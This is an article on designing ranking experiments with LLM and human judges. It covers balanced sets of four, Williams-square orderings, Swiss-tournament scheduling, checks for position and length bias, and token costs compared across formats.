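This works because the clockwise distances between the four starting positions are all different. The distances from 0 to the others are 1, 3 and 9 steps, those from 1 are 2, 8 and 12, and together the four positions give every distance from 1 to 12 exactly once. Any two answers therefore appear together in exactly one set.

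Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. It is balanced because every pair of items appears together equally often, and incomplete because no set contains all the items. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used a design of the same size in *A best-worst scaling survey of medical students’ perspective on implementing shared decision-making*. They arranged 13 factors, such as trust and privacy, in 13 sets of four, and 574 students named the most and least important factor in each set.

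One pass through the sets is rarely enough. Under the Plackett–Luce model, 13 rankings of four items give only about as much information as 50 separate comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues' minimum of ten comparisons per item would require 130 for 13 items. Three passes give the equivalent of about 150 and take 156 readings, the same number as comparing every pair once.

Three people could make one pass each. The team should match the answers to the 13 numbers at random for each person, so that the sets group the answers differently each time. Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) also varied the matching in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*. They showed people 31 faces in 31 balanced sets of six, using eight different assignments of faces to numbers.

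### Set size and overlap

Two counting rules limit the possible designs. The number of items times the appearances of each must equal the number of sets times the set size, as *On Ordinal Covering of Proposals Using Balanced Incomplete Block Designs* (2009) explains for reviewers sharing out proposals. Each item must also meet all the others equally often. If each of the 13 answers meets the other 12 once, these are the choices:

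| Set size | Sets | Readings | Value in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 156 | 78 |
| 3 | 26 | 78 | 61 |
| 4 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 20 |

The last column assumes that the answers are nearly equal and that the judge ranks as accurately in large sets as in small ones. A single list of 13 gives the most information per reading, but it strains the judge most, and you can't tell from it whether the other answers affected the result. Sets of four are a compromise. Sets of five don't work here because each answer would need to appear three times, and the resulting 39 readings can't be split evenly into sets of five.

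The circle method also works for some other numbers of answers. Seven answers fit into seven sets of three, starting from positions 0, 1 and 3. Twenty-one answers fit into 21 sets of five, starting from positions 0, 1, 4, 14 and 16.

*A study on Chinese consumer preferences for food traceability information* reports that best-worst sets usually contain three to seven items. It also recommends keeping this number fixed, because people may read a change as a hint about what the researchers want.

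Often no balanced design fits the study. *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (2018) covers one such case, in which the organisers of a poster competition may not know in advance how many judges will come. A simpler solution is to shuffle the whole list of items several times and cut each shuffle into sets, so that every item appears equally often. The team then checks that shared items link all the sets, either directly or through other sets.

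*JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) compared ways of choosing sets in a simulation where the judge never made a mistake, so every error came from missing comparisons. With 55 items in 11 sets of ten, a design in which any two sets shared exactly one item scored 0.87 on nDCG@10. Shuffling the list and cutting it into sets scored 0.86, overlapping windows along the list scored 0.81, and sets drawn at random scored 0.74. Random sets did worst partly because they sometimes left an item out.

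The Bradley–Terry model scored only 0.10 on the best of these designs. One likely reason is that an item that never loses has no finite strength, so the software can't find a best estimate. The same could happen after a single pass with 13 answers if one comes first in all four of its sets. Li and Ding recommend a weak prior for a similar problem in their own model. The prior pulls extreme estimates slightly towards the middle.

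### Order within a set, and ties

In the list of sets above, every answer appears once in each of the four places, so reading the sets as printed balances position, but not which answer comes immediately before which. Answer 1, for example, only comes immediately after 0, 12 or 8, never after any of the other nine.

A Williams square balances both. For a set of four answers A, B, C and D, it consists of four orders:

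| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each answer appears in each position once and directly follows each of the others once. The first set would appear in four orders: 0, 1, 9, 3; 1, 3, 0, 9; 3, 9, 1, 0; and 9, 0, 3, 1. Clinical researchers use these squares when patients take several drugs in turn and one drug may still be acting when the next begins. An odd number of items needs a pair of squares, as in the drug trial *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)*, so sets of five would need ten orders, compared with four for sets of four.

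Judging 13 sets in four orders each takes an LLM 52 calls, while judging all 78 pairs in both orders takes 156. Across the 52 calls, each answer directly follows each of the other 12 exactly once.

Balancing which item comes before each one probably helps only a little. Li and Ding simulated judges that accepted or rejected six items in sequence. Williams squares raised the chance of finding the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points over random orders with a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no detectable difference with one modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A square takes no more judging than the same number of random orders, so there is little reason not to use one. Showing one set in four orders still can't average out the influence of the answers in it.

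Whether to allow ties depends on what the team will do with the verdicts. If it only wants an order, it can require a full ranking. Near-equal answers may then swap places from one call to the next, which will make their estimated strengths similar. If the team will act on single verdicts, it needs a tie option, because a forced choice can look more certain than it is. Yagubyan's two judges kept picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

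Another way to get fewer ties is to choose prompts on which two systems clearly differ. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) sorted prompts by how far the two models' word probabilities diverged. In the top fifth, people called up to 54% fewer ties than in a random sample. This saves work if you only need to know which system is better, but a win rate on those prompts doesn't describe ordinary use, where the systems may usually be equally good.

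### When to choose comparisons adaptively

The team can judge every pair if there are 13 answers, but 150 answers make 11,175 pairs. Adaptive scheduling can then save work by skipping most comparisons with a predictable winner.

Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026), in *SABER-MATH*, used a Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, to build a test for programs that search for related mathematics problems. For each of 1,000 problems, the model GPT-OSS-120B judged which of 150 candidates were most relevant. The tournament worked as follows:

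1. In the first round, the program paired the candidates at random, and the judge picked the more relevant one in each pair.
2. In each later round, the program started with the candidate that had the fewest wins and gave it the opponent with the closest number of wins that it had not yet met. It then did the same for the rest.
3. After 20 rounds, the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results.

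This took at most 1,500 comparisons per problem. The resulting ranking put about 700 pairs, or 6%, in the opposite order from the ranking based on all 11,175 comparisons.

To check the rankings, two of the authors judged 200 pairs of candidates themselves. The Swiss ranking agreed with their judgments 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a ranking from all the comparisons and 75.6% for a tournament of the same length with random pairings. These results support the saving of nearly 90% well. They don't give good support for an advantage over random pairing, because with 200 pairs the 95% interval for an agreement of 78% runs from about 72% to 83%.

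Adaptive scheduling makes sense when there are many items, the judge responds quickly and the team mostly cares about the order. It makes less sense for 13 answers, since 13 rounds are enough to compare every pair. It also suits human judges less well than models, because each round has to wait for the previous one. Because adaptive pairing inflates reliability coefficients, the team should set aside some randomly chosen pairs and use them only to test the finished ranking.

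### Seven checks

The limits below are working rules based on the results in this and earlier sections. No study has tested them as pass marks.

| Check | How to do it with 13 answers | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same judgment | Run the 13 sets again, unchanged | More than about 8 of the 78 pairs change order |
| Reverse the order | Run each set backwards | Clearly more pairs change than on a repeat, or one position wins over 60% of pairs |
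| Move items to other sets | Give the answers new numbers and rebuild the sets | Clearly more pairs change than on a repeat |
| Add or remove an option | Judge the leading answers in pairs, then add a damaged copy of one | Clearly more changes than on a repeat, or changes that all favour the same answer |
| Count preference cycles | Count them in each pass through the sets | Close to a quarter of the possible cycles |
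| Split the judges in half | Correlate the scores from two random halves | Below about 0.7 |
| Compare with new people | Ask people who supplied none of the labels | The judge agrees with them clearly less than they agree with one another |

The team repeats the same sets first to see how much the results change when the sets don't. If repeating the sets changes the results for 4 pairs and rebuilding them changes 12, the other answers in a set probably affect how each answer is judged. A difference between 4 and 7 could be chance, so the team should run the checks on several questions and add up the results. It should also try a second wording of the instructions. In Yagubyan's study, a new wording with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

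A judge can give consistent answers when a comparison is repeated and still favor one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges, showing them each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose each position about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a repeat reliability above 0.95, but they chose one position in about 62% and 69% of comparisons, respectively. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 50.2%.

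Cycles are easy to count in the 13-answer design because one pass gives a winner for every pair. If wᵢ is the number of other answers that answer i beats, the number of cycles is

286 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

There are 286 groups of three answers. In 52 of them, all three answers appear in the same set, so a single ranking covers them and they can't form a cycle. In each of the other 234, the three pairs come from three different sets, so a judge who ranked at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, or about 58 cycles. A few cycles among answers of similar strength are harmless. Cycles among answers far apart in the ranking suggest that the judge is changing its criteria.

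Splitting the judges works poorly with so few items, because a correlation of 0.7 across 13 answers has a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.90. The team would need more questions, not just more judges, to narrow it. A single LLM judge can't be split, so the team could compare two models or two wordings instead.

The team should report a chance-corrected measure of agreement with people and say how it treated ties. Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two labels are equally common. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and kappa probably includes them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the two measures differed by only about 10 percentage points.

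The people should also judge the team's own material, because an LLM judge's rank can change with the material. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. At least two people should judge many of the same pairs, so that there is a human agreement rate to compare with. Georgiev and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 75% of the pairs they both judged, but with only 20 such pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

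Most of these checks would miss a steady preference for longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone can't separate an item's quality from a bias tied to one of its traits, because each item's strength combines both. Including two versions of the same content, one longer than the other, solves this problem for length. Suppose a padded copy beats the original 60% of the time, and a different answer as long as the padded copy beats the original 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, length accounts for nearly all of the different answer's advantage, and at equal length it would beat the original about 52% of the time. This assumes that the padding didn't change the copy's quality.

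Finally, the team should record every reply that doesn't follow the requested format, such as a ranking that lists one answer twice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* includes such failures and how the software handles them in its audit of LLM judges. If the software fills in a default, such as the order in which the answers appeared, it can introduce its own position bias.

### Comparing formats at equal cost

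Ranking four answers takes more work than comparing two, so comparing the formats at an equal number of judgments favours rankings. The table compares 78 pairwise comparisons with rankings of four under three definitions of "equal", using the Plackett–Luce value of 3.8 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

| Held equal | Rankings of four | Value in comparisons | Advantage over 78 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
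| Number of judgments | 78 | 299 | 3.8 times |
| Answers read | 39 | 150 | 1.9 times |
| Time, at the pace of OCR's examiners | 26 | 100 | 1.3 times |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears once time is equal.

In an experiment by Burton and colleagues, each person either rated 31 faces for trustworthiness or made best-worst choices in 31 sets of six. When people repeated the task a few days later, their scores correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.76 for best-worst choices and 0.63 for ratings. But the best-worst group saw faces 186 times and gave 62 answers, while the rating group gave only 31, which may explain part of the difference. By the standard formula for adding repeated measurements, rating each face twice would raise 0.63 to about 0.77, though this is optimistic because people may simply remember their first rating. Sessions took about seven minutes, but the researchers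 don't report the time for each format.

For LLM judges, the number of tokens needed depends on the length of the text. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 200, not counting the judge's output. Judging all pairs in both orders then takes 156 × 1,400 = 218,400 tokens, and judging the 13 sets in four orders takes 52 × 1,800 = 93,600. Scoring each answer separately six times would take as many tokens as judging the sets. With answers of 2,000 tokens, the totals are 780,000 for pairs and 468,000 for sets, and judging the sets takes as many tokens as scoring each answer 12 times. A fair trial would compare the sets with 6 or 12 scores per answer, rather than one.

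Single scoring can be hard to beat when agreement is weighed against the number of calls. In SABER-MATH, it agreed with the annotators 75.0% of the time, 3 points less than the Swiss ranking. Scoring 150 candidates takes 150 calls, a tenth of the number the Swiss tournament needed.

A method that uses fewer tokens can still take longer. Dedov had GPT-4.1-mini rank 1,000 shuffled documents, up to 100 at a time. A sliding window used about 180,000 tokens, scored 0.735 on nDCG@10 and took 62 seconds. Overlapping sets, with each document in two of them, used about 190,000 tokens and scored 0.687, but took only 7 seconds because the model ranked the sets in parallel. A search engine would use overlapping sets because its users are waiting, while a company grading answers overnight would use the sliding window for its higher score.

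### A format for each purpose

| Purpose | Judge | Length of item | Format | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an answer is good enough | People or LLM | Any | Single scoring against criteria | Inference: a comparison can't show this |
| Put many items in order | People | Words and phrases | Best-worst choices from sets of four | Evidence |
| Put many items in order | People | Essays | Pairs | Evidence; the case for packs of four is mostly inference |
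| Find errors | People | Short passages | Two versions side by side, with errors marked in both | Evidence, from one translation study |
| Pick the better of two answers | Strong LLM | A paragraph to a page | Pairs in both orders | Evidence |
| Pick the better of two answers | Small LLM | A paragraph to a page | Mean of the score probabilities | Evidence, from 2024 models |
| Rank search results | LLM | Passages | Sets of about 20, or scores with seven grades | Evidence |
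| Put about a dozen answers in order | LLM | A paragraph to a page | Balanced sets of four in four orders | Inference |
| Give each item its own verdict | LLM | Any | One item per prompt | Evidence |
| Measure variety | People or LLM | Any | Several outputs from each system together | Some evidence for people, inference for LLMs |

The entry for a dozen answers combines two findings from other tasks. GPT-4o ordered six chatbot answers in one list about as accurately as it did in pairs, and overlapping sets worked well for search results. Before relying on the 13-answer design, a team should try it on a few questions where it already knows the right order, and compare it with repeatedly scoring each answer on its own at the same cost.
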